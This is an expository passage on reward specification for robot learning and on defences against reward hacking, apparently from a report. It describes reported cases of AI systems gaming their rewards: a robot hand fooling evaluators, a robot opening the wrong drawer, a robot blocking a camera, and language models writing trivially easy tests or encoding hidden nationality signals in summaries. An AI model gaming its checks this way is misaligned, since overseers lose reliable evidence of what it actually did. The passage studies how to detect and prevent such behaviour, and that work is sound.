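$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},\qquad R_i=\sum_t \hat r(o_t^i,a_t^i)$$

The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts who will win. If the reward totals are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the option with the higher total is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent to 71 and caps every prediction at 95 per cent. Without this allowance, a few careless answers could badly distort the rewards.

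They tested the method on eight standard tasks for simulated robots and hid the usual reward from the learner. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the usual reward. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no standard reward. It needed about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, reports that the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

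Human judgement was also fairly cheap. People took three to five seconds per comparison. For the Atari games in the same study, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

The researchers removed other sources of information about the task, such as the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls over, which they replaced with a penalty that the robot had to learn about. They also removed the standard penalties for large joint forces, because a person watching a clip can't see force. A reward learned from such clips would therefore do little to discourage a robot from pressing too hard on a patient's arm.

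The reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that nobody has compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a learner playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model reflected only part of what mattered because it was based on early clips. Comparing clips throughout training fixed this.

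OpenAI reports that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead held its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's viewpoint and fooled the evaluators. Dharna and colleagues explain that the evaluators saw the scene from a single camera, which made depth hard to judge. More comparisons would not have helped. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

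The evaluators made the mistake here, so the reward model may have predicted their choices perfectly. The training does not require the robot to represent the evaluators or their beliefs, though researchers often describe the behaviour as deception. Hovering in front of the object is easier than grasping it, and if evaluators approve of both equally, training does not favour the grasp.

### Examples of the finished state

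A designer can also collect pictures of the finished task and of unfinished or failed attempts, and train a network to tell them apart. The network, called a success classifier, outputs the probability that a new picture shows success. The robot gets a reward of 1 if this probability is above some threshold when the attempt ends, and 0 otherwise.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of checking robots' behaviour, describes two such systems. ConRFT trains a classifier on human-labelled demonstrations and uses its output as the reward while a real robot practises. AutoEval uses a classifier to grade a robot's attempts with nobody present, and has run for 24 hours at a time. A classifier is seldom necessary in simulation, because a program can look up where every object is.

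A classifier that is given only the final state lets the robot use any method. It would accept a can that the robot had pushed into place, but also one that the robot had moved there after knocking over everything else on the table, provided the damage was out of view. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that reduces visible clutter by hiding things in the wrong cupboards and under tables. A classifier trained on photographs of tidy rooms would probably label that room tidy.

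Even a low error rate can cause trouble early in training, when real successes are rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts, and the classifier passes every success and 2 per cent of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, it passes 100 successes and 198 failures, so about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures. Training can still make progress if these failures have nothing in common, but if many of them involve the same trick, such as blocking the camera, training will reinforce it.

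Wan and colleagues distinguish between using a classifier to grade finished policies and using it as a reward. For grading, the classifier's average error rate is a reasonable guide to how far to trust it. A classifier used as a reward has to meet a stricter standard, because training searches for behaviour that scores highly, so one rare kind of mistake may spoil the result.

### Rewards written by a language model

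Reward functions are usually short computer programs, and language models write programs well. *Eureka* (2023) describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4 read a description of the task and the simulator's code, then wrote several candidate rewards. The system trained a policy on each candidate and ranked the policies by the benchmark's measure of success. GPT-4 then received a report on the training and revised the best candidate, and the cycle repeated.

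Eureka's rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in another, which tested dexterity. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) gives the overall figure as 83 per cent of 29 tasks, which included spinning a pen. The human rewards were a respectable baseline because they were written by the reinforcement learning researchers who had designed the tasks.

Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, yet they often trained better policies. The paper concludes that the system can discover principles of reward design that "may run counter to human intuition". That may be right, but a weak correlation is not enough to show it, because two rewards can look quite different and still describe the same task. Potential-based shaping, for example, can change the reward at every step without changing which policy is best.

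Eureka also needed more than a description in words. It ranked its candidate rewards using a measure of success that people had already written for each task. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) identifies this as a serious limitation, because the system cannot define good performance for itself. Eureka automates the shaped reward, which helps a robot learn, but the objective is still the benchmark's measure. If the task were tidying a room, somebody would still have to supply a measure of tidiness, and any flaw in it would affect which reward Eureka chose.

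Eureka's successors mostly improve its search for rewards. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate rewards in a tree and searches more in branches that have already produced good policies. It is perhaps the leading successor, since *MLREF* (2026), which reuses parts of earlier rewards, names RF-Agent and Eureka as the state of the art. *R²E* (October 2026) objects that both systems keep asking the language model for the same kind of answer, and instead gives the model several specialised roles.

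All of these systems need a lot of computing, because the only way to find out how well a reward trains a robot is to train one with it. In one benchmark, the tests in *RF-Agent* allowed each method 80 candidate rewards per task. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* describes a method that needs less computing, with only one trial after each call to the language model, but notes that Eureka's approach achieves more where lengthy training is practical.

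Language models have also begun to supply the missing measure of success. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes an updated version of Eureka's procedure in which GPT-6 Astra builds the simulated task, writes the program that evaluates attempts, and judges which candidate reward did better. The process can therefore start from words alone, but the evaluation is no longer an independent check on the reward. If the model misinterprets the request, both may contain the same mistake, and the robot could score well on both without doing what was asked.

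### Scoring progress on video

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and can answer questions about them. Given a video of a robot and a description of its task, it can estimate the robot's progress. A single model could in principle provide rewards for any task somebody can describe, with no new code or labels.

Zhai and colleagues built such a model, called VLAC. It receives two images and a task description, and outputs a positive number if the second image is closer to the goal and a negative one if it is farther away. It learned this mainly from more than 3,000 hours of video of people and 1,200 hours of robot recordings, all of successful attempts. Nobody had to label how much progress each image showed, because the researchers assumed that progress increases with time. For images *i* and *j* from a recording of *T* images, the score that the model learned to predict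 was

$$c_{i,j}=\frac{j-i}{T-i}$$

In a recording of 100 images, going from image 20 to image 60 counts as 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining 80 images. Going back from 60 to 20 counts as −1. A robot that goes forward and then back therefore loses more than it gains, so accurate scores would not reward it for going in circles as the simulated bicycle did. The researchers also paired some videos with the wrong description and set the score to 0, so that the model would learn to take the words into account.

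They then used VLAC to train real robot arms to scoop rice, unfold a mat, move a bowl and sweep rubbish off a table. The policies had first learned from about 100 demonstrations. Over 200 practice episodes, their success rate rose from about 30 to about 90 per cent. It averaged 98 per cent when an operator supplied extra demonstrations for difficult situations. However, each measurement used only ten trials per task, and nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 55 per cent to nearly 100.

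VLAC's training data may also make it a poor guide to unforeseen solutions. In a recording of someone inserting a plug, the plug gets steadily closer to its socket. The AlphaNIST robot put its plug down and picked it up again, which a model trained only on direct insertions would rate as going backwards. VLAC might therefore discourage the kind of method that giving a robot only an objective is meant to allow, although Zhai and colleagues did not test this.

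Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, published in September, train a reward model on the robot's own attempts, including the failures. It predicts the probability that the current attempt will eventually succeed, given what the cameras have shown so far:

$$p_t=P(\text{success}\mid o_0,\ldots,o_t)$$

The only label is whether the whole attempt succeeded. At the last moment of an attempt, the model learns to predict this outcome. At every earlier moment, it learns to match what a slightly older copy of itself predicts for the next moment. Information about the outcome therefore spreads backwards through the attempt. This works because a correct probability equals the average of the probabilities that may follow it. If a grasp has an even chance of raising the probability of success to 0.9 or lowering it to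 0.3, the probability before the grasp is 0.6.

The robot's reward at each step is *p*<sub>t</sub> − 1, which is never positive. If the reward were *p*<sub>t</sub> alone, a robot that stayed just short of success, with *p*<sub>t</sub> at 0.9, would earn 90 points over 100 steps, far more than it could by finishing quickly. With the subtraction, it would lose 10 points over the same 100 steps.

Wu and colleagues tested several rewards on the LIBERO household tasks, with 6,400 practice episodes for each group of tasks. Their own reward raised the success rate by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the group. On the longest tasks it added 10.8 points, compared with 2.2 for a reward based on the espresso-making robot's. A reward for success alone lowered the rate by 1.4 points, and Robometer, a reward model trained on a large collection of robot videos, lowered it by 13.8.

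On real robots, the researchers kept retraining the reward model as the policy changed. The overall success rate rose by 20 to 26 percentage points, and by 35 or 36 points in conditions that differed from those in training. The overall rate was 8 to 12 points higher than with a fixed reward model and the same data.

This design should be more tolerant of strange methods than VLAC. If putting a plug down often leads to success, the reward model can learn that from the robot's experience. But someone or something still has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Wu and colleagues also give partial credit to failures that resemble successes, which makes learning easier but may encourage near misses.

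### Failures that score well

Models that score video make some surprising mistakes. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was meant to put it. In another video, a robot pulled a drawer open as requested, and the model gave it 2 out of 5. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model asked for a yes or no judged too many failed attempts successful. Accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced these errors in a sample of 40 human-labelled attempts.

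Performance on familiar videos is also a poor guide to performance on new ones. Wu and colleagues measured how well reward models separated successes from failures on LIBERO, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The larger version of VLAC scored −0.01 and Robometer scored 0.03. After further training on LIBERO, these models scored 0.23 and 0.85. Wu and colleagues' own model scored 0.98, but it had the advantage of learning from attempts by the same policy that produced the test videos.

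Robots can learn to exploit errors in the judgements used to train them. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a vision-language model's judgements learned to trigger false reports of success and could not do the task. This failure is easy to notice because the robot never completes the task.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that is much easier to miss. They trained robot policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open, using Robometer's scores for some policies and the simulator's exact measurement of the middle drawer for others. They then tested both kinds on a real arm without further training. In the table, "wrong drawer" means the robot opened the upper drawer further and did not complete the task.

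| Training reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Exact measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer, upper drawer put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Given a random success by the starting policy and a failure involving the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. A designer who looked only at the success rate would have missed this and concluded that Robometer was working. Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time when the failure was chosen at random. In most of the other failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to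 recognise.

The same difference explains what training did. Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. Under the best policy for such training, the probability of each possible attempt is proportional to

$$\text{starting probability}\times e^{r/\beta}$$

where *r* is the attempt's score and a smaller β means stronger training. On average, Robometer gave successes 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the remaining attempts must have averaged about 0.18. If we treat these averages as the score of every attempt of each kind and set β to 0.5, successes rise from 17 to 29 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent. These figures are close to the measured ones. Both kinds of attempt replace the low-scoring ones, even though successes score slightly higher.

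Designers can therefore look for the problem before training. They run the starting policy, label a few hundred attempts, and check whether any kind of failure scores better than the attempts it would replace. Luo and colleagues applied this check in nine studies, and it predicted the direction of the change every time, although they made two of the predictions after training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one beside it. The check predicted a problem, and training on Robometer's scores raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20 to 69 per cent.

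The last row of the table shows their repair. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the request didn't mention back where it had started, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer, so the robot gained nothing by moving the wrong drawer. The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator in which objects can be put back, and it fixes only this kind of mistake.

A robot can also exploit a scoring model without any further training. Some systems generate several possible actions, score them and carry out the one with the highest score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows that this method can go wrong when the scores are imperfect. Suppose that each candidate has a 1 per cent chance of being a bad action that the scoring model rates above all good ones. A robot that considers one candidate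 will choose such an action 1 per cent of the time, but one that considers 100 will do so 63 per cent of the time.

### Who judges, and at what cost

The four ways of stating an objective differ in how much they ask of people and in where they are vulnerable.

| Objective stated as | Who or what judges | Main cost | What the robot can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of clips | People, then a model of their choices | Hundreds or thousands of comparisons for each task | Anything the clips hide, and behaviour nobody has compared |
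| Examples of the finished state | A classifier trained on people's labels | Labelled successes and failures for each task | Scenes unlike the examples, and harm done along the way |
| Words turned into code | A program written by a language model, usually chosen with a measure written by people | A training run for every candidate reward | Mistakes in the program or the measure |
| Words and video | A vision-language model | A very large collection of videos, then little for each score | Failures that look like progress, such as opening the wrong drawer |

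Wan and colleagues find that the easier a judgement is to obtain and the more often a robot can get one, the less it usually reveals about whether the task was done. People's verdicts are closest to what people want, but collecting them at every step of training is impractical. Designers therefore use a small number of them to train or test a substitute that is easier to obtain judgements from, and the robot then practises with that substitute.

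To check how much of an improvement is real, Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training with several reward models that it did not train on. If the policy's score rises by 0.20 on its own reward model and by an average of 0.05 on the others, only a quarter of the gain has been confirmed. This test is sensible as long as the other models make different mistakes, which they might not in the drawer experiment. Luo and colleagues repeated the training with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, which gave wrong-drawer failures the same average score as successes, 0.95. If designers had used it to check the policy trained on Robometer, it would probably have given the wrong drawer a high score too.

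## Limiting what a robot may do without dictating how

Every practical reward has errors, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable proxies shows that an imperfect reward carries no general guarantee against hacking if the robot may adopt any policy. Designers can restrict the policies or the training by forbidding certain outcomes, having the robot allow for mistakes in its reward, or controlling which experiences it learns from. These measures leave the method open, but a restriction that blocks an exploit may also block a good method nobody has thought of.

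### Limits that no reward can outweigh

Suppose a robot arm earns 10 points for assembling a product, and a shortcut earns 5 more but breaks a connector. If the designer subtracts 3 points for each breakage, the shortcut earns 12 and the careful method 10, so training favours breaking connectors. A penalty of 6 would make the careful method score higher, but only until the robot found a shortcut that earned 7 extra points. To choose a safe penalty, the designer would have to know how much the highest-scoring harmful method could gain, and that may be a method nobody has foreseen.

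Constrained learning takes breakages out of the reward and counts them separately as a cost. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where *J* is the expected return, *J*<sub>C</sub> is the expected total cost of an episode and *d* is the limit. If each breakage costs 1 and *d* is 0, the shortcut is forbidden whether it is worth 5 or 500. A constraint can also express goals that no single reward captures exactly, such as the robot taxi's limit on average energy use.

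Lagrangian relaxation, a common way to solve the problem, turns the limit back into a penalty and adjusts its size during training. The learner maximises *J* − λ(*J*<sub>C</sub> − *d*), and the program raises λ as long as the cost is above the limit. In the example, the shortcut stops being worthwhile once λ passes 5. Until then the robot keeps breaking connectors, which is acceptable in a simulator but expensive on a workbench.

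The limit also applies to an average. With *d* at 0.01, a policy may break a connector in one out of 100 assemblies, and it gets more reward if it does. Similarly, a limit on average force would allow an occasional very hard push, like the one the simulated care robot gave its patient's arm.

If something must never happen, engineers can add a separate monitor that checks each action before the robot carries it out and blocks unsafe ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) calls this shielding. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner that manages a data centre's workload and may do anything it likes within safe limits. The paper adds that this works only in well-understood surroundings, where designers know which actions are dangerous.

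Even a crude limit can work for real humanoids. Seo and colleagues trained their robots under a rule that only their feet could touch the ground. The robots walked robustly, but the rule also kept them from learning to get up.

Other rules that seem sensible would have excluded some of the best discoveries. "Never let go of a part before it is in place" would have stopped the AlphaNIST robot from putting down its peg to get a better grip. A ban on pressing parts against the table would have stopped OmniReset's robot from adjusting its grip on a table leg the way it did. Designers will probably rule out fewer useful solutions if they limit the harm itself, such as excessive force, than if they limit the movements they associate with it.

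Constraints don't correct a flawed reward. Singha points out that a learner can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit its reward. The arm that flipped a brick instead of stacking it, for example, broke nothing and hurt nobody.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, and it may be a poor guide in others. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it.

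In one example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, where it works, but she forgets that there might be lava and includes no penalty for it. A robot that follows the reward literally therefore drives straight through the lava.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they tested them:

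$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto e^{\beta V(w^*,\tilde w)}$$

Here *w̃* is the written reward and *w*\* the true one. *V* is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test situations, and a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one the designer wrote. The test maps had no lava, so two possible true rewards that differ only in how bad lava is give the same *V*. The written reward is therefore no evidence for one over the other, and the robot has to treat both as possible.

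The robot deals with this uncertainty by planning for the worst case. Suppose the direct route takes 4 steps, 2 of them over lava, and a detour takes 8. Each step subtracts 1 point, and the robot treats −10, 0 and +10 as possible values for each lava square. In the worst case the direct route scores −24, while the detour always scores −8, so the robot takes the detour. It would do the same if those squares were worth +10 each, although the direct route would then score +16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids an unexpected pot of gold as well as unexpected lava.

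Researchers tested the method on simulated grid maps, with 5 per cent lava in the test maps and none in training. The cautious robot avoided lava that the literal one drove into. In another version, two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to the real target, which both sensors recognised.

The researchers then removed the lava detector and gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each square. The method still worked well when the designer's reward used these measurements directly. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target and the reward used only the labels. The labels are not a simple weighted sum of the measurements, which made the possible true rewards harder to infer. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot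 can measure, and it requires a lot of planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer about uncertain cases, and a robot that could ask would not have to give up the gold.

MIT researchers have tried a related idea on a real robot arm. *MIT helping robots perform complex tasks without many rules* (Matheson, 2020) describes a robot that learned to set a table from 30 human demonstrations. It gave a probability to each of 25 possible interpretations of the task, written as logical formulas describing what had to happen and in what order. Depending on how much flexibility they wanted, the designers could have it satisfy the most likely formula, for example, or minimise the risk of failure. The robot made six mistakes in 20,000 simulated attempts and none in several real ones. If a fork was hidden, it set the rest of the table and added the fork when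 it appeared.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, measure how far to trust a written reward by its correlation with the true one. They start from a reference policy, an existing policy whose behaviour is known. The correlation *r* describes how closely the written and true rewards agree in the situations that this policy visits. The learner then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

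$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R\in\mathcal R_r}\ J_R(\pi)$$

where 𝓡<sub>r</sub> is the set of all rewards that have this correlation with the written one.

They worked out the worst case exactly. Suppose we rescale both rewards so that they average 0 under the reference policy, with a standard deviation of 1. The true improvement over the reference policy is then at least

$$r\,x-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-x^2}$$

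where *x* is the new policy's average written reward and χ² measures how differently the two policies behave. With *r* at 0.6, a policy that scores 1 on the written reward but behaves very differently (χ² = 2) might be worse than the reference policy by 0.2. A policy that scores only 0.9 but stays closer to it (χ² = 0.9) is better by at least 0.3, so the method prefers it.

The guarantee applies only if the new policy takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. The correlation contains no information about new actions, so their worst case is unlimited. If the reference policy had always grasped cans, the method would treat pushing them as potentially disastrous. It therefore excludes the kind of discovery that makes an open objective attractive.

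Liu and colleagues tested their method on traffic, epidemic control, insulin doses, a tomato-watering game and a language model, but not on a robot. The method did better in the worst case than an earlier one that simply penalises departures from the reference policy, and it remained competitive on the true reward. Nobody knows *r* in advance, so the researchers tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. They chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin.

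They recognise that this can make policies too cautious, and offer a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. The worst case in this version is a list of weights, which designers can read to see where a policy is vulnerable. But the version's advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training, which in practice may well be the ones the designer forgot.

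Singha instead reduces the reward wherever several learned value estimates disagree or human ratings vary. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in small grid worlds, with a program standing in for the human raters. The method depends on errors producing disagreement, but the people fooled by the hovering robot hand might all have given the same wrong answer.

### Checking what an experience would teach

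Keeping a policy close to familiar behaviour is a blunt restriction. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) instead restrict which experiences the robot may learn from, and leave its behaviour unrestricted.

Their learner first practises on experience that contains no exploits, and learns to predict rewards and long-term returns. Later, when it receives a reward that differs noticeably from its prediction, the program makes two copies of it. One copy trains for a while with the new experience included, and the other trains for equally long without it. The program then runs both resulting policies and scores them with the original learner's estimates:

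$$\hat G=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\hat r_t+\gamma^n\hat Q_n$$

Here *r̂*<sub>t</sub> is the predicted reward at step *t*, and *Q̂*<sub>n</sub> is the estimated return after the first *n* steps. The learner keeps the new experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other copy.

In one test, a simulated arm earned its ordinary reward for moving its tip close to a target with little effort. The researchers added 50 points for holding the tip in a certain small region for 15 steps, to simulate pressing a button that tampers with the reward. An ordinary learner discovered the bonus when a target happened to lie in that region. A copy trained on this experience learns to go there even when the target is elsewhere. This copy scores worse on the original estimates, which count the distance from the target but not the bonus, so the learner discards the experience.

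The table shows the three simulated robots in the study. The bonuses for the last two imitate faulty speed sensors.

| Robot | Intended task | Misleading bonus | Training time without check | Training time with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, an arm | Reach a target | Holding its tip in a certain region | 75 min | 135 min |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Run forward | Hitting the ground hard while running fast | 68 min | 206 min |
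| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Run forward | Dipping its front while running fast | 65 min | 272 min |

In ten runs with each robot, learners with the check did about as well as learners trained on the true reward. They did slightly worse with HalfCheetah, perhaps because the check rejected some legitimate experiences.

Opryshko and colleagues also proved that if the estimated return of each policy is within ε of its true return, the check rejects any experience that would make the copy trained on it worse than the other copy by more than 2ε. Under the same condition, it never rejects an experience that would make the copy trained on it better by more than 2ε. So a good unforeseen method can pass if the existing estimates are accurate enough to show its benefit. In a box-moving game, for instance, the learner accepted an unexpected 5-point bonus that did not interfere with the task.

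However, nothing guarantees that ε is small in situations the learner has never seen. A sparse reward would probably be a problem too. If the early experience included no completed assemblies, the estimates would give completion no value, and the check might reject the first success as an exploit.

The robot experiments are also weaker evidence for the check than they seem. When the researchers fixed the reward predictions after the first stage and accepted every experience, the learners still matched those trained on the true reward on all three robots, although one Ant run went badly wrong. The check made a clear difference in a grid world where the shortest path crossed a forbidden square and a supervisor was present to penalise crossing it only half the time. Without the check, nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run of a learner trained on the true reward.

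Random movement was unlikely to find the misleading bonuses, so the early experience it provided was almost certainly free of exploits. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not stop the circling boat if the boat had already learned from its early experience to value the targets. Their robot experiments also used the simulator's exact physics to compare the two copies. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, and the researchers tested such a model only in the box-moving game.

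### Rewarding steps that make sense in advance

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, including those from an exploit the action made possible. Farquhar and colleagues remove this incentive by training the learner to maximise only

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

for its next action. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to predict this without seeing the result. Approval resembles a shaped reward, but unlike potential-based shaping it is meant to change which policy training favours.

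In the experiment closest to robotics, a simulated robot on a grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the robot can block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. If the intended method takes 20 steps and blocking the camera takes 50, the robot earns 0.8 points with the first and 1.5 with the second, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera.

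With MONA, pushing a box in front of the camera brings no immediate reward, and an overseer would see no reason to approve of it. The researchers calculated approval from a policy that did the task as intended, and the learner then pushed in one box without blocking the camera. When they let the learner take more future rewards into account, it became more likely to block the camera. When they added errors to the approval, it had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with large errors, though, it did the task as intended if it looked far enough ahead but not too far.

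They also tested MONA on language models. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but so easy that a poor program could pass them. A model trained with MONA scored lower on the tests it wrote but higher on a separate set it had not written.

In another task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality in the summary by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.

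This protection disappeared when the researchers based approval on results. They let a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and based approval on the copy's decision, and the hidden signals came back. An overseer who waits to see whether a strange action works may therefore reward the exploit that the action made possible.

MONA does not prevent exploits that take only one step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. It also rules out good plans that nobody can understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn this way. They do not recommend MONA for present systems, whose mistakes they consider limited and usually detectable.

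A robot trained this way might still learn to tap a nut round its thread, because an engineer can predict that each tap will turn the nut a little. It would be less likely to learn to bring a distant connector closer before fitting a rod, unless the engineer understood why that would help. The engineer would also have to decide what counts as a step. AlphaNIST's policy makes 375 decisions in 15 seconds, far too many to judge one by one. The engineer could judge larger steps, such as a whole grasp, but a larger step leaves more room for an exploit.

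### Telling an invention from an exploit

After training, someone still has to decide whether to accept what the robot does. Krakovna and colleagues place inventions and exploits on one spectrum, with no objective test to separate them. They note that even the flipped brick is a good sign for a researcher comparing learning algorithms, because the learner has found a new way to earn its reward. It is a failure only for someone who wanted the bricks stacked. Because the verdict depends on the purpose as well as the behaviour, examining the robot alone cannot settle it, but a designer who knows the purpose can still check several things.

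The most useful check is a measure of success that played no part in training. Using a camera to check that one brick was on top of another would have exposed the flipped brick, and the separate set of tests did expose the language model's poor programs. The measure should use different sensors and assumptions from the reward, or it may have the same flaw. The robot should also be unable to tamper with it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers often assume a robot can't affect the way its task is specified, which may be true in a sealed simulator but not in the physical world. If designers repeatedly use the measure to choose among dozens of policies, they start to select ones that happen to score well without doing the task.

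Designers can also change things that should make no difference. Randomised simulators do this during training, and a tester can do it afterwards by moving the board, replacing a part or switching to another simulator. The evolved circuit that picked up radio waves would have failed as soon as someone moved the computers. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground by exploiting errors in the simulator. A method that fails after a small change may just be delicate rather than an exploit, but the designer now knows what it depends on.

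A method can pass both checks and still be unacceptable. The fusion controller's new strategy, for example, worked but strained the machine. Testers therefore need to record forces, wear and anything else that changed, including objects the robot was not asked to touch. Writing down beforehand what would be unacceptable helps, because people may excuse a clever method once they have seen it work.

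Rare harm is the hardest to find by testing. If a method breaks a connector once in 1,000 assemblies, 100 trials have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>). Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 trials. Running that many is easy in a simulator, if it models breakage correctly, but takes weeks on a single real arm. Limits on force and speed reduce the damage from faults that testing misses.

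By this standard, nut tapping is a promising invention that nobody has fully tested. The nut ends up where it should, but only in simulation, and AlphaNIST does not report what repeated tapping would do to a real thread.

### What European law requires of machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery, including machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. The control system must not make such a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function, the system must also be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

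Another rule requires the manufacturer to prevent a machine from changing its own settings or rules, including while it is learning, in ways that could create a hazard. Most machines also need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode.

Much like constrained learning, the law therefore limits where a learning machine may go and what job it may do, but leaves the method open. A robot that taps nuts or pushes cans could comply if it stays within its task and space and causes no hazard. The rules would not necessarily stop a robot from exploiting its reward harmlessly. For example, an arm that flips bricks all day may be safe even though it does nothing useful.

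Where relevant, machines of this kind must also tell their operators clearly what they are going to do and why. That could be difficult for a robot whose policy turns sensor readings directly into motor commands, because the policy produces no plan to display.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, but its list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". The term seems to cover a robot that keeps learning in a customer's factory, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose policy was trained in a simulator and fixed before sale. The requirement might apply to a learned system that stops an arm when somebody comes near, but would not normally apply to a policy that only fits pegs. The European Union also exempts machinery designed specially for research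 and used temporarily in laboratories, which may cover many experimental robots.

These requirements become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide from the safety equipment manufacturer Pilz (2023). According to the compliance website CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which gives the same date, products lawfully sold under the older rules before then do not have to meet the new ones.

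The Regulation has been amended twice. A 2024 amendment concerns goods needed in a crisis. The second came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Machinery had been due to fall under both the Regulation and the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU decided that this might cause overlaps, so most of the AI Act's requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.
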